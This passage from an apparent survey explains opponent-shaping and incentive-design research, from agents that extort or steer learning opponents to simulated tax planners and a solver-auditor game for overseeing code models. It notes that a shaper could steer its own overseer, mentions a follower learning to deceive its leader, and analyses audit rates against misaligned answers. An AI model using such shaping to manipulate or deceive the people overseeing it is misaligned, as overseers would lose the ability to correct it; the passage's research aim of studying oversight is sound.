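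Reinforcement learning barely improved on naive play in the grid games, as the table shows, so Khan and colleagues relied on evolution strategies, which try many random variations of a network and move towards the ones that score well. An earlier version of their paper, *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), lists the settings for these games: 1,000 generations of 1,000 variations, each playing through a learning run of 500 episodes with 128 steps per episode. Training one shaper therefore took a million learning runs, or 64 billion steps.

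### When both sides are shapers

M-FOS agents cooperate with each other only after training that starts against naive learners and gradually replaces them with other M-FOS agents. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, worked out why the naive learners matter. They first used a prisoner's dilemma simple enough to compute every gradient exactly, with 2 added to each of the payoffs above.

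An agent trained to maximise its return over a naive learner's whole learning run learned to extort that learner, even when the agent started out always defecting. When two agents that had learned extortion this way then trained against each other, both became cooperative. The extortion strategy in the example above suggests why. Two copies of it would soon get stuck in mutual defection, since neither ever cooperates after both defect. But each copy also rewards the other for cooperating more, so training pushes both away from extortion.

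Agents that trained only against other learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. A learning-aware agent updates its parameters only at the end of a long run, so during a run the other agent has no learning to observe or influence. Neither agent therefore experiences that defecting now will make the other less cooperative later. In a mixed pool, playing against naive learners gives agents that experience and moves them from defection towards extortion, while playing against other learning-aware agents moves them from extortion towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues found the same balance in LOLA, where two agents cooperate when they look a few steps ahead but try to extort each other when they look 20 steps ahead.

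Meulemans and colleagues had to correct a bias in M-FOS to get these results from sampled games. Learners usually update on a batch of games played in parallel, which changes how heavily a shaper should weigh future rewards. Suppose there are 100 parallel games. If the shaper defects once, it gains 1 in that game, but the learner becomes slightly less cooperative after its next update, and the shaper loses 0.02 in each of the 100 games that follow. The total loss is 2, so defecting is a mistake. M-FOS's update counts the immediate gain in full but averages the later loss over the batch, so it compares 1 with 0.02 and favours defection. The corrected method, COALA-PG, divides both by the batch size.

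The correction determined the outcome when the agents were recurrent networks in a mixed pool. COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners, without being told which kind of player they faced. With M-FOS's update, the whole group ended up defecting.

COALA-PG also did well in a small grid game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river and each player can freeze the other for a few steps. Naive learners trained alongside a COALA-PG agent cleaned more than it did. They still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because the players froze each other less and more apples grew.

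### Adaptation without weight updates

All the learners described so far adapt by changing their parameters. A sequence model, such as a language model, can also adapt within a single episode by using what has already happened in it, while its parameters stay fixed. Weis and colleagues showed that a shaper can exploit this kind of adaptation too.

Weis and colleagues trained a sequence model to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against randomly generated fixed strategies. The model learned to identify the strategy it was facing and move to a best response during the game. They then froze the model and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, drawing the frozen model into cooperating on unfair terms within each game. When two such extortioners trained against each other, they ended up cooperating, as Meulemans and colleagues' agents had.

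The whole process also works in a single training run. Agents that played half their games against each other and half against random fixed strategies learned to cooperate, even with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and no separate naive learners. They ended up in mutual defection if they trained only against each other, or if they were told who the opponent was at the start of each game. In that second case, they had no need to adapt during play, so the other agent had no adaptation to shape.

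So freezing a model's weights does not protect it from shaping if it still adapts to the conversation or task in front of it. Its overseer can influence how it adapts, and so can anyone else who interacts with it repeatedly. But these experiments used small networks and a single game with two moves, and a language model's adaptation in ordinary use may be much harder to steer.

### Shaping a language model's training

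*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tests the approach with a method called ShapeLLM on Gemma 2, a language model with about two billion parameters. One copy of the model is the shaper and another is a naive learner. Both train with PPO, updating only a small set of added weights. The prompt states the payoffs, and each move is a single letter. Training is divided into trials of five 20-round episodes, with five games running in parallel. The naive learner updates after every episode, while the shaper updates only after the whole trial, to raise its total reward. The shaper's prompt also includes a count of how often each outcome has occurred in the trial so far, which replaces the recurrent memory used in the Shaper method.

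In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In Chicken, each player gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3.

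| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The prisoner's dilemma result goes well beyond extortion. An opponent that best responded would always get at least 1, which would limit a committed shaper to 3.67. Here the opponent gets only 0.10. Judging by the scores, it cooperates in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. The opponent probably keeps cooperating because it defects too rarely to learn that defecting would raise its score. It updates on 100 rounds at a time, and at this rate those rounds contain about one defection or none. During training, the shaper reduced its own cooperation quickly at first, held it steady while the opponent continued to cooperate, then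 slowly reduced it to almost nothing.

The shaper's extra information doesn't explain its success. A naive learner that also saw the counts of past outcomes, but only from the current episode, did no better than before in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken, whether it came out ahead depended on how the two players happened to start.

Shaping still worked when the opponent's initial behavior changed. Using different letters for the moves changed how often the untrained opponent cooperated, from roughly 75% down to 25%, but the shaper still earned between 3.95 and 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma. Changes to the prompt mattered more. With the payoffs laid out as a table, the shaper's score fell to 3.50 and its opponent's rose to 0.53. When the prompt listed the moves in reverse order, both players began by cooperating about 99% of the time, and in some runs neither ever tried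 the other move. Adding a reward for varied play fixed this in the prisoner's dilemma, but one Chicken run in five still ended with both players swerving.

These tests are weaker evidence of robustness than they may seem, because each one trained a new shaper. The learning rate and other settings also varied between experiments. The opponent starts from scratch only once, at the beginning of training, and the final scores come from the same pair playing together. The results show that a shaper can steer a language model it trains alongside, but not whether it could steer one it had not trained with.

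In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained larger language models with a one-step version of the idea, adding a simplified form of LOLA's shaping term to PPO. During training, the same model plays both sides of two word games. On seven unrelated strategy games, the added term raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 56.7 with ordinary PPO to 60.1, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 62.1 to 64.3. These scores measure how well the trained models play. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the models could steer an opponent that was still learning.

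### Conflicting aims and repeated runs

In all the games with a separate shaper and learner, the shaper maximises its own return, so how well the learner does depends on whether their interests overlap. A further experiment in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* isolates this by raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6 while leaving the naive learner's payoffs unchanged. The shaper then leads the learner into cooperation and cooperates in return, and the learner earns 2.86 instead of 0.10. Since only the shaper's payoffs changed, the difference comes entirely from the shaper's goals.

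An overseer can therefore steer an agent that doesn't share its aims, but the agent's responsiveness to rewards doesn't protect it if the overseer's aims are bad. Goodwill alone isn't a complete solution either, because if the shaper's reward were the sum of both players' payoffs, it would do better to cooperate whatever its opponent did, and the opponent could then defect freely.

The same methods could also work against an overseer, because a shaper needs no authority over the other player. An agent would be in the shaper's position if its training rewarded whatever had worked best over many revisions of a developer's checks. The follower described earlier was in a similar position when it learned, by replaying whole games, to deceive its leader.

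The need for repeated runs is a more immediate obstacle for an overseer of large models. Each of the programming experiments took about 28 GPU-hours. At that rate, the million learning runs used to train one grid-game shaper would take about 28 million GPU-hours. An overseer of bank customers or competing companies can't reset them and repeat the run at all.

An overseer could practise on cheap stand-ins, such as small models or simulated customers, then apply what it learned to the real agent. This would require shapers to work on learners unlike those they trained with, and the evidence that they can is mixed. Shaper still works with new random starting points and with an opponent that suddenly stops learning. But when Khan and colleagues paired shapers that had trained only against naive learners, Shaper earned 7.32 and M-FOS 5.08 in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, about as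 little as two naive learners earn. None of these experiments trained a shaper on a small model and then tested it on a larger one.

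## Simulated economies and trials with people

A simulated government can repeat a tax year many times to find a better schedule, which a real government can't do. Since 2020, researchers have trained planners that set taxes, payments or shares of a common fund for groups of learning agents. These planners resemble real overseers more than most players in the games above do, because they set rules for many agents at once. In two of the projects, researchers also tested the resulting rules on people playing for money.

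### Sharing a common fund

Balaguer and colleagues trained their leader with the replay method described earlier. In the method's inner loop, new followers learn under a fixed rule. The outer loop then uses either meta-gradients or evolution strategies to adjust the rule so that the leader's total return over the course of the followers' learning increases.

Balaguer and colleagues tested both versions on 12 two-player games. In 11 of them, the trained leader only matched the best of several simple alternatives, such as tit-for-tat or always choosing the selfish action. It had a clear advantage only in the prisoner's dilemma, where it also beat a leader using LOLA. Most two-by-two games probably leave a trained leader little to improve on, because some simple strategy already brings the follower to the right response.

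In a public-goods game, four participants each choose what fraction of an endowment to put into a common fund. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and the leader decides how to divide it, aiming to maximise average welfare. If everyone gets an equal share, a participant who contributes 1 gets only 0.4 back, so selfish participants contribute nothing. If shares are proportional to contributions, each participant gets back 1.6 for every 1 contributed and eventually learns to contribute everything.

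No rule can improve on that final outcome, because total welfare is highest when everyone contributes everything. The trained leader still beat the proportional rule in simulation, so its advantage must have come from the ten steps while the participants were learning. Under the proportional rule, a simulated participant with an endowment of 0.5 raises its contribution by only 3 percentage points per step. A leader that rewards extra contributions more steeply gets the participants to full contribution sooner.

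Balaguer and colleagues tested the trained rule, without retraining it, on 236 online groups of four people. Each group played ten rounds under each rule it faced, and its members earned bonuses in proportion to their returns. The trained rule again produced more welfare than the alternatives. But many participants dropped out, and the software made random choices in their place. The analysis left out these choices, which made up 39% of all responses. Leaving them out doesn't remove their influence, because the people who stayed shared a fund with about one and a half random players on average. The comparison could also be biased if people were more likely to leave under rules that paid them badly. The trial is encouraging but weak evidence that a rule designed for gradient learners works on people.

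### Paying agents to cooperate

A leader can also change behaviour by paying for it. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) trained agents to pay one another. Ordinary reinforcement learning is bad at this because it evaluates an action by what follows in the same episode. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has updated its policy, usually over several episodes, so the payer sees an immediate cost and no benefit.

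Their method, LIO, traces the benefit through the recipient's update. Write θ′ for the recipient's policy after one learning step under the payment rule r. By the chain rule, the payer's return W changes with r at the rate

dW(θ′)/dr = ∇W(θ′)ᵀ ∂θ′/∂r.

The factor ∂θ′/∂r measures how the payment changes what the recipient learns, and ∇W(θ′) measures how much that matters to the payer. The formula is close to the earlier LOLA update for an overseer, but LIO waits until the recipient has updated, then estimates ∇W from new games played with the updated policy. The payer also subtracts the cost of its payments.

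A small example shows where this can fail. Suppose an agent pulls a lever with probability q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and learns by adjusting z with a step size of 1. Each pull costs the agent 1 and is worth 10 to the payer, which currently pays 1 per pull. Raising the payment by a small amount d raises z by q(1 − q)d and q by [q(1 − q)]²d. The payer gains ten times the increase in q but pays more for every pull that would have happened anyway.

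| Current chance of pulling | Payer's gain per unit of extra payment | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.010 |

The payer raises its offer when the agent pulls the lever 50% of the time but lowers it when the agent pulls 1% of the time, even though getting the agent to pull would be very profitable in the long run. At 1%, the agent pulls too rarely to learn much from the payment, and the payer looks only one update ahead, which is too short to show the benefit. Yang and colleagues kept their agents exploring for this reason, and they list as an open problem the danger that costs will drive payments to zero too early.

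They tested LIO on a game called Escape Room, in which a player earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if enough other players pull a lever. Each player who pulls it loses 1. The best possible total is 9 with two players, one of whom must pull the lever, and 8 with three players, two of whom must pull it. LIO agents came close to both totals. Selfish learners without payments never cooperated. Agents that treated payments as ordinary actions succeeded in some runs and failed in others, whether they used standard reinforcement learning or LOLA. LIO also worked, but more slowly, when each agent had to estimate the others' policies from their behaviour.

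In a version of the earlier river-cleaning game, one of the two LIO agents became a cleaner, and the other collected apples and gave the cleaner rewards. At first the apple collector rewarded successful cleaning much more than shots that missed the waste. Later it rewarded misses too, probably because the cleaner had stopped missing and the distinction no longer affected training. An overseer's rule can therefore get worse without affecting its results, since the errors concern behaviour that the current agent no longer shows.

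Agents can also use payments to exploit others. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but a LIO agent paired with a naive learner paid it to cooperate and then defected. With the payoffs used earlier, a payment of just over 1 is enough to induce the learner to cooperate. The learner would then get about −2, as it would under mutual defection, while the payer would get about −1.

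*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same calculation for a central designer that pays all the agents and tries to maximise their total reward. Its method, MetaGrad, applies the chain rule to each agent's update and adds up the results. In Escape Room, MetaGrad reached the best possible totals after payments, 26 with five players and 40 with ten. A designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning solved the game in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the tuning experiments.

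### Setting taxes while workers learn

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a planner to set income taxes in a small simulated economy in *The AI Economist*, and published a longer study under the same main title in 2021. Four or ten agents move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade, and earn coins by building houses. Skilled agents earn more per house. Each agent's utility rises with coins and falls with work, and an extra coin adds less utility if the agent already has many.

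An episode lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner picks a rate for each of seven income brackets in steps of five percentage points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The agents then receive equal shares of the revenue. The planner sees market prices and what each agent owns, but not the agents' skills.

This planner trains at the same time as the agents, with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, and neither differentiates through their learning nor replays it. Training them together is unstable because when the taxes change, the agents should behave differently, and their new behaviour changes which taxes look best. Random tax rates early in training can be especially harmful, because inexperienced agents that work hard, build little and lose most of their income to tax may learn to do nothing. The planner then learns from an economy in which nobody works.

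Zheng and colleagues steadied the training in stages:

1. The agents first learn without taxes, while the cost of working rises gradually to its full level.
2. Taxes then begin with a maximum rate of 10%, which rises gradually to 100%.
3. During the early part of this second phase, a bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation) keeps the planner's choices varied, so the agents experience many different schedules.
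4. The bonus then shrinks, and the planner begins to favour the schedules that produce the most welfare.

The planner's ability to anticipate the agents comes mostly from the third step. The agents can see the current tax rates, so practice under many schedules teaches them how to respond to each one. When the planner later tries a new schedule, they can adjust within the same episode, without further training, so the planner can learn from something close to their settled response. The agents also train with a higher learning rate than the planner and make ten times as many updates, which is a mild form of timescale separation.

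Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula published by the economist Emmanuel Saez in 2001. It sets the marginal tax rate at a given income to

(1 − G) / (1 − G + ae).

Here G is the weight the planner gives to people above that income, a measures how many people are near that income relative to the number above it, and e is the elasticity, the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin. In a simple economy where each agent makes one decision and the formula is optimal, the planner found nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the larger economy, the planner did better than the formula.

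| Study | Agents | Measure of welfare | Gain over the Saez formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | Equality × productivity | 16% |
| 2021 | 4 | Equality × productivity | 12% |
| 2021 | 4 | Average utility, weighted towards the poor | 8% |
| 2021 | 10 | Equality × productivity | 8.6% |
| 2021 | 10 | Average utility, weighted towards the poor | 2% |

Weighted utility is the fairer comparison, because the Saez formula is designed to maximise a weighted sum of utilities, not the product of equality and productivity. On that measure, the advantage almost disappears with ten agents.

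The results also depend on the elasticity used in the formula. In the four-agent economy, a standard estimate from incomes and taxes gave about 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare with a value of about 3. If G is 0.5 and a is 2, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the tax rate from 22% to 8%. The standard estimate is too low partly because the agents trade. When the planner raises taxes on the best builder, that agent buys less wood and stone, and poorer agents in lower tax brackets lose income. The 2020 study used an estimated elasticity, while Zheng and colleagues in 2021 searched for the value that worked best, so the 2021 gains are measured against a stronger version of the formula.

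Yang and colleagues tested MetaGrad on a smaller version of the same economy. Without training in stages, it produced more welfare than both the US federal tax schedule and a planner modelled on Zheng and colleagues'. That planner never overtook the US tax schedule, even with staged training. This contradicts Zheng and colleagues' original result, although Yang and colleagues reproduced only the core of their method and used much shorter episodes. Yang and colleagues suspect that staged training is hard to tune because it adds many settings.

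MetaGrad's planner looked only one update ahead, which caused problems. In one run that began with trained workers, it taxed the most skilled heavily. Incomes became nearly equal at once, before the workers had learned to work less, and measured welfare reached an early peak around episode 1,300. Productivity then collapsed, reaching its lowest point near episode 8,900, and recovered after the planner changed its tax policy. The planner's lookahead had captured the gain in equality but not the slower fall in output. In another of the four runs with trained workers, welfare dropped suddenly after about 150,000 episodes.

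### Learned tax avoidance

The agents in Zheng and colleagues' economy learned to reduce their taxes by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. It works when higher incomes face lower marginal rates. If the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above that, an agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax, while one that earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 50. With the two rates reversed, the steady earner would pay 20 and the other 50. In the 2021 study, agents avoided tax this way under the trained planner's taxes but not under the US schedule, in which rates rise with income.

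The planner's advantage over the Saez formula already allows for the avoidance, because the planner trained alongside agents that were doing it. This is a strength of the approach, since a one-year model of taxation cannot represent income shifted between years. However, the simulation can reveal only the kinds of avoidance that its list of actions permits, and the agents could not hide income, misreport it or move to another economy. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the gains "suggestive rather than decisive" partly for this reason.

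According to Rawat, a later tax simulation based on US data scaled up to 10,000 households, which also learned to avoid taxes. In another method, each follower responds to the overall distribution of behaviour instead of to every other follower separately, so the number of interactions to compute grows in proportion to the population instead of its square. The method alternates between training followers to near their best response and improving the leader, and it has been run with up to 1,000 followers. Its taxes reportedly raised output per person to four times the level under the Saez formula and nineteen times the level under the 2022 US schedule. No plausible tax reform could raise output that much in a real economy, so these figures probably reflect the simulator more than the effects of taxes.

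### From simulated workers to people

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested one of their tax schedules on US participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Groups of four played a simplified version of the game under four systems in random order: no taxes, US taxes, the Saez formula and the trained schedule. The participants couldn't trade, because none of the trading interfaces had been usable enough, and only building counted as work. They also earned less than the simulated agents, so the researchers shrank the income brackets by a factor of three.

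In a first batch of games, the trained schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. In a second batch, it produced significantly more weighted utility than all three alternatives. The 16% gain from the simulation did not reappear, but the trial was not a direct test of it, because the simulated planner could change its rates every year while the participants faced one fixed schedule. Zheng and colleagues had picked that schedule from several that did well in simulation. They also found that planners with more random policies transferred less well.

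The analysis left out 14 of the 125 games because the participants' total income was below 1,000 coins, which often indicated connection problems or idle players. But the study also uses total income to measure productivity. If one tax system discouraged people from working, this rule could have removed some of that system's worst results.

People also blocked one another's access to resources and trapped other players in corners, which the simulated agents had not done. The simulated agents had no reason to, since they could profit by trading with the players they would have blocked. A planner that trains only on such agents therefore doesn't encounter obstruction during training.

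Language models may offer a more varied set of stand-ins. *LLM Economist* (2025) describes a planner that sets taxes each year for a population of language-model workers, each with its own persona and a skill level based on US census data. But even workers with realistic descriptions may not react as real people would. Rawat cites a warning that models built by imitating human responses may fail when people know they are being modelled and act strategically.

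### When followers have several best responses

Most of these planners assume that a rule leads to one predictable response. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, allow each of several followers to have more than one best response. They let the leader choose the payments r and the followers' behaviour θ together:

maximise W(θ) − cost(r), provided that θ earns the followers as much as any other behaviour would under r.

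This avoids inverting the matrix of second derivatives that appears when a leader differentiates at the response the follower settles on. But the calculation assumes that an indifferent follower will do what the leader prefers.

In an example from the paper, one follower changes its behaviour for a payment of 1 and the other for 2. The leader gains 5 if either changes and 6 if both do. The leader's best plan is to pay only the first follower, for a net gain of 4. As in the two-by-two game, the leader can break the tie at little cost, here by offering 1.01.

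Finding the best plan can be harder than fixing the tie. Paying nobody, paying either follower alone and paying both are all points where a small change in the payments brings no improvement. Wei and colleagues prove that their method approaches such a point, but it may not be a good one. They tested it on two simulated robots that had to be paid to visit a goal other than their favourite. They ran it three times from the same payments, each time with a different initial guess about the robots' behaviour. The leader's final score was 8.94 when the guessed behaviour suited the leader for both robots, 1.75 when it did so for only one, and 0.07 when the guess was the robots' own best responses.

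A leader can try many initial guesses in private and use the best result. To do this, it needs an accurate model of each follower, including the follower's rewards and how the follower's actions change its situation.

### Learners of an unseen kind

The planners differ in how much they must know about the agents they govern.

| Planner | What it needs | Learning it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
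| Nested loops with differentiation | The followers' parameters, rewards and learning rule | A whole learning run |
| Nested loops with evolution strategies | Followers that it can restart many times | A whole learning run |
| LIO and MetaGrad | The agents' parameters or a fitted model of them, their rewards and their learning rule | One update in the reported experiments |
| Zheng and colleagues' tax planner | Observable economic activity, and agents that train alongside it | Responses already learned under many tax schedules |
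| Wei and colleagues' method | A full model of each follower's task | The settled response only |

A planner that needs little information about its followers may still fail on new ones. A planner that uses evolution strategies uses no information about how its followers work internally, but its rule still reflects how the followers in its training happened to learn. The trials with people give some evidence that rules can transfer, but they don't show which differences between learners make a rule work less well.

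*MERMAIDE* (Banerjee, Phade and colleagues, 2023) tested this more directly. Its planner tries to get an agent to choose one particular action out of ten by changing the agent's rewards. The planner observes only the agent's choices. During training, one network learns to predict the agent's next choice, and another learns a reward-changing rule that can adapt to a new agent with a little practice. The score is the number of times in 200 rounds that the agent picks the planner's preferred action, minus a penalty for each change to the rewards.

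The agents use a standard learning rule called UCB, which favours actions whose rewards are still uncertain. A higher UCB setting makes the agent explore more. After one practice episode with each new agent, the planner scored as follows.

| | Tested on agents that explore little | Tested on agents that explore a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on agents that explore little | 154 | 87 |
| Trained on agents that explore a lot | 132 | 99 |
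| No changes to the rewards | 3 | 12 |

A planner trained on cautious agents scored 67 points lower on adventurous ones, mostly because adventurous agents are harder to steer, even for a planner trained on them. Training on the wrong kind of agent lowered scores by only 12 points in one direction and 22 in the other.

The planner also worked with agents whose learning rule it had not trained on. After training on UCB agents, it scored 103 with agents that usually choose the action that has given the best rewards so far but pick at random 10% of the time. A planner trained on those agents scored 133.

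Banerjee and colleagues show that a planner can steer learners it has not encountered before, at a moderate cost. But both learning rules are simple methods for choosing from a short list, and the practice episode requires a separate copy of the agent that the planner can experiment on. The agents also don't consider how their choices affect the planner, so the test doesn't cover agents that mislead the planner to get better rules.

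## Training experiments that choose rewards by the model they produce

A company that trains its own language model can test rewards much as a simulated government tests taxes, because it controls both the rewards and the training. Researchers have tried this on small models, some by changing the rewards during training and watching what happens, and others by calculating beforehand how a model will respond to each reward.

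### A solver and an auditor

An overseer may have to train two models at once, one that does the work and one that checks it. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this as a game between a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to check each answer. They borrow the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. The auditor needs incentives too, because checking uses resources.

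Let a be the probability that the solver gives an honest, aligned answer, and p the probability that the auditor checks it. The solver earns r_A unless an audit exposes a misaligned answer, in which case it gets the lower reward r_M. A misaligned answer also brings the solver a benefit Ω, which stands for anything else in training that favours a plausible wrong answer over an admission of ignorance. The auditor earns r_catch for exposing a misaligned answer, loses r_fp for challenging an aligned one, and pays r_audit for every audit. The expected rewards are

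solver: r_A + (1 − a)[Ω − p(r_A − r_M)]

auditor: p[(1 − a)r_catch − a·r_fp − r_audit].

If the solver is always honest, audits only cost the auditor, so it stops. The solver then does better by misbehaving, which makes audits worthwhile again, and frequent audits make the solver honest. The only equilibrium is therefore a mixed one, in which each player randomises at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. Setting the two square brackets to zero gives

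a = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp), p = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

Suppose r_catch is 1, r_audit is 0.2, r_fp is 0.6, Ω is 0.3 and the solver's penalty gap, r_A − r_M, is 1. At equilibrium, the solver is honest 50% of the time and the auditor checks 30% of the answers. Doubling the penalty gap cuts the share of answers checked to 15% but leaves honesty at 50%, because the solver's equilibrium behaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards. Doubling r_catch instead raises honesty to 69%.

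Economists call this result the paradox of penalties. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, harsher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to it more than the equilibrium predicts.

The paradox disappears if the overseer can commit to a rate of auditing. If it checks 31% of the answers, whatever the auditor would prefer, honesty becomes the solver's best response. Doubling the penalty gap lowers the necessary rate to just over 15%. Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar protocol, in which a judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. If the judge is accurate, a random share above 30% deters the solver even when the auditor flags nothing. Agarwal and colleagues did not test the protocol in training.

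### Why the rewards keep changing

Two naive learners would circle the mixed equilibrium rather than settle at it. With the numbers above, the solver becomes more honest whenever p is above 0.3, and the auditor checks less whenever a is above 0.5. Steps of any fixed size make these updates spiral outwards, as in the earlier game where one player earns xy and the other −xy.

The equilibrium is also a poor outcome for the overseer, since half the answers are misaligned. The overseer would prefer honest answers and no audits, but a solver that nobody checks gains Ω by misbehaving. Agarwal and colleagues propose keeping the models near that preferred outcome by changing the rewards as the models learn. Language models adapt gradually, so an overseer might raise the reward for catching misbehavior when audits become rare, before the solver learns to take advantage. The theory doesn't guarantee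 that this will work.

In the experiment, the solver writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor sees the program and either abstains or writes a test that it expects the program to fail. The overseer assigns a value to each outcome, separately from the rewards it uses in training.

| Outcome | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|
| Correct program, no false alarm | 1.0 |
| Wrong program, auditor catches it | 0.5 |
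| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Solver's output exceeds the length limit | 0 |
| Correct program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, auditor misses it | −1.0 |

The overseer chooses among eight reward profiles, each a full list of rewards and penalties for both models. In the default profile, the solver earns 1 for a correct program, 0.1 for abstaining or for a wrong program that the auditor misses, and −1 for a wrong program that the auditor catches. The other seven profiles change some of the solver's or the auditor's values. For example, one raises the solver's reward for abstaining to 0.55, and another raises the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 1.7.

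Each round of training has four steps:

1. A controller picks one of the eight profiles.
2. The solver trains under it for 75 steps while the auditor stays fixed, and then the auditor trains for 75 steps while the solver stays fixed.
3. Both models work on separate test problems, and the controller measures the average value to the overseer.
4. The controller updates its estimate for that profile, and the next round continues with the same two models.

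The controller chooses profiles by discounted Thompson sampling. It keeps an average result for each profile and reduces the weight of every past result by 10% per round, because a profile that suited the models early may not suit them later. It then draws a random score around each average and uses the profile with the highest score. The draws vary more for profiles with little recent evidence, so the controller keeps trying them.

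Rewards change slowly so that the models have time to adapt before the controller judges the profile. With one run per setting and about the same total training, 40 rounds of 150 steps per model gave better results than 80 rounds of 75, while 160 rounds of 38 left the models at a lower value. This fits the earlier theorem in which an overseer that reacts too quickly loses the leader's position.

This is the black-box search described in the first section. The overseer has no explicit model of learning and assumes that what worked recently will work again. It judges a profile only by the round in which it was in use, so a later failure would not count against the profile that caused it. The search takes little compute because the controller never restarts the models. All 80 trials fit into one training run, for which Agarwal and colleagues allocated about 60 GPU-hours, including evaluation.

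### Fewer wrong programs and more abstentions

Agarwal and colleagues used copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters, as the solver and the auditor. They count a wrong program as a hallucination if the solver submits it instead of abstaining. Before training, 61.9% of the solver's outputs on 200 test problems were hallucinations. The rates after 80 rounds were as follows:

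| Training method | Solver hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Changing reward profiles | 28.6% |
| Default profile throughout | 59.8% |
| Simple right-or-wrong rewards throughout | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The difference is large, but each method had only one training run, so the results don't show how much they would vary by chance.

A solver can also reduce hallucinations by refusing to answer. In a separate run, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining. It hallucinated on 1% of its attempts, solved 1.5%, and abstained on the other 97.5%. The solver trained with changing rewards was much more selective about when to abstain. When the researchers forced it to answer every problem, 86% of its programs failed on the problems it would have skipped, compared with 58% on all the problems.

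The default profile failed because the auditor almost stopped writing tests, abstaining 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which made errors rarer and audits less rewarding, as in the theory. But the solver was still wrong on most of the test problems, and the reward table may be enough to explain the abstention. Under the default profile, an auditor loses nothing by abstaining on a wrong program. If it writes a test, it loses 0.15 when the test misses the error, 1 for a false alarm and 2 for invalid output.

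An inactive auditor also removes the solver's incentive to abstain. If the auditor catches half of all wrong programs, the default rewards make an attempt worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 38%. If the auditor catches none, an attempt always earns at least as much reward as abstaining.

It is less clear that the controller's choices caused the improvement. Its final estimates for the eight profiles ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, while the random draws around them had a standard deviation of more than 0.3, so by then it was choosing almost at random. Over the whole run, it used each profile between 8 and 11 times. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare it with a controller that used the profiles in turn.

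A better fixed profile might also have done well. Averaged over the eight profiles, the reward is 0.17 for abstaining and 0.01 for an uncaught wrong program, whereas the default profile gives 0.1 for each. None of the fixed baselines rewarded abstaining more than an uncaught error, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from changing the rewards and how much from a different average reward.

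Most of the improvement came from the solver. Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of the run and measured each pair's value to the overseer. The original pair scored −0.053 and the final pair 0.213. The final solver with the original auditor scored 0.176, while the original solver with the final auditor scored 0.085. The auditor may therefore have mattered mainly because it put pressure on the solver during training. Training also worked with an auditor weaker than the solver, as a run with a three-billion-parameter auditor reached 0.17.

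The improvement transferred only partly to LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. On 400 of its problems, the solver trained with changing rewards hallucinated 56.75% of the time, compared with 84.00% for the solver trained with right-or-wrong rewards. But it abstained much more often, and it scored lower on overall value than the solver trained with right-or-wrong rewards, the solver trained alone and the original model. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that its tendency to abstain no longer suited the difficulty of the problems.

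The value table is another possible explanation. It gives 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches and only 0.1 for an abstention. When the solver was forced to answer the LiveCodeBench problems it would have skipped, it failed 99% of the time. Abstaining on such problems seems sensible, but it lowers the total whenever the auditor would have caught more than about 73% of the errors. An overseer that chooses rewards by their results needs to measure the right result, and this measure can score attempts that will almost certainly fail above abstentions.

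### Calculating the response in advance

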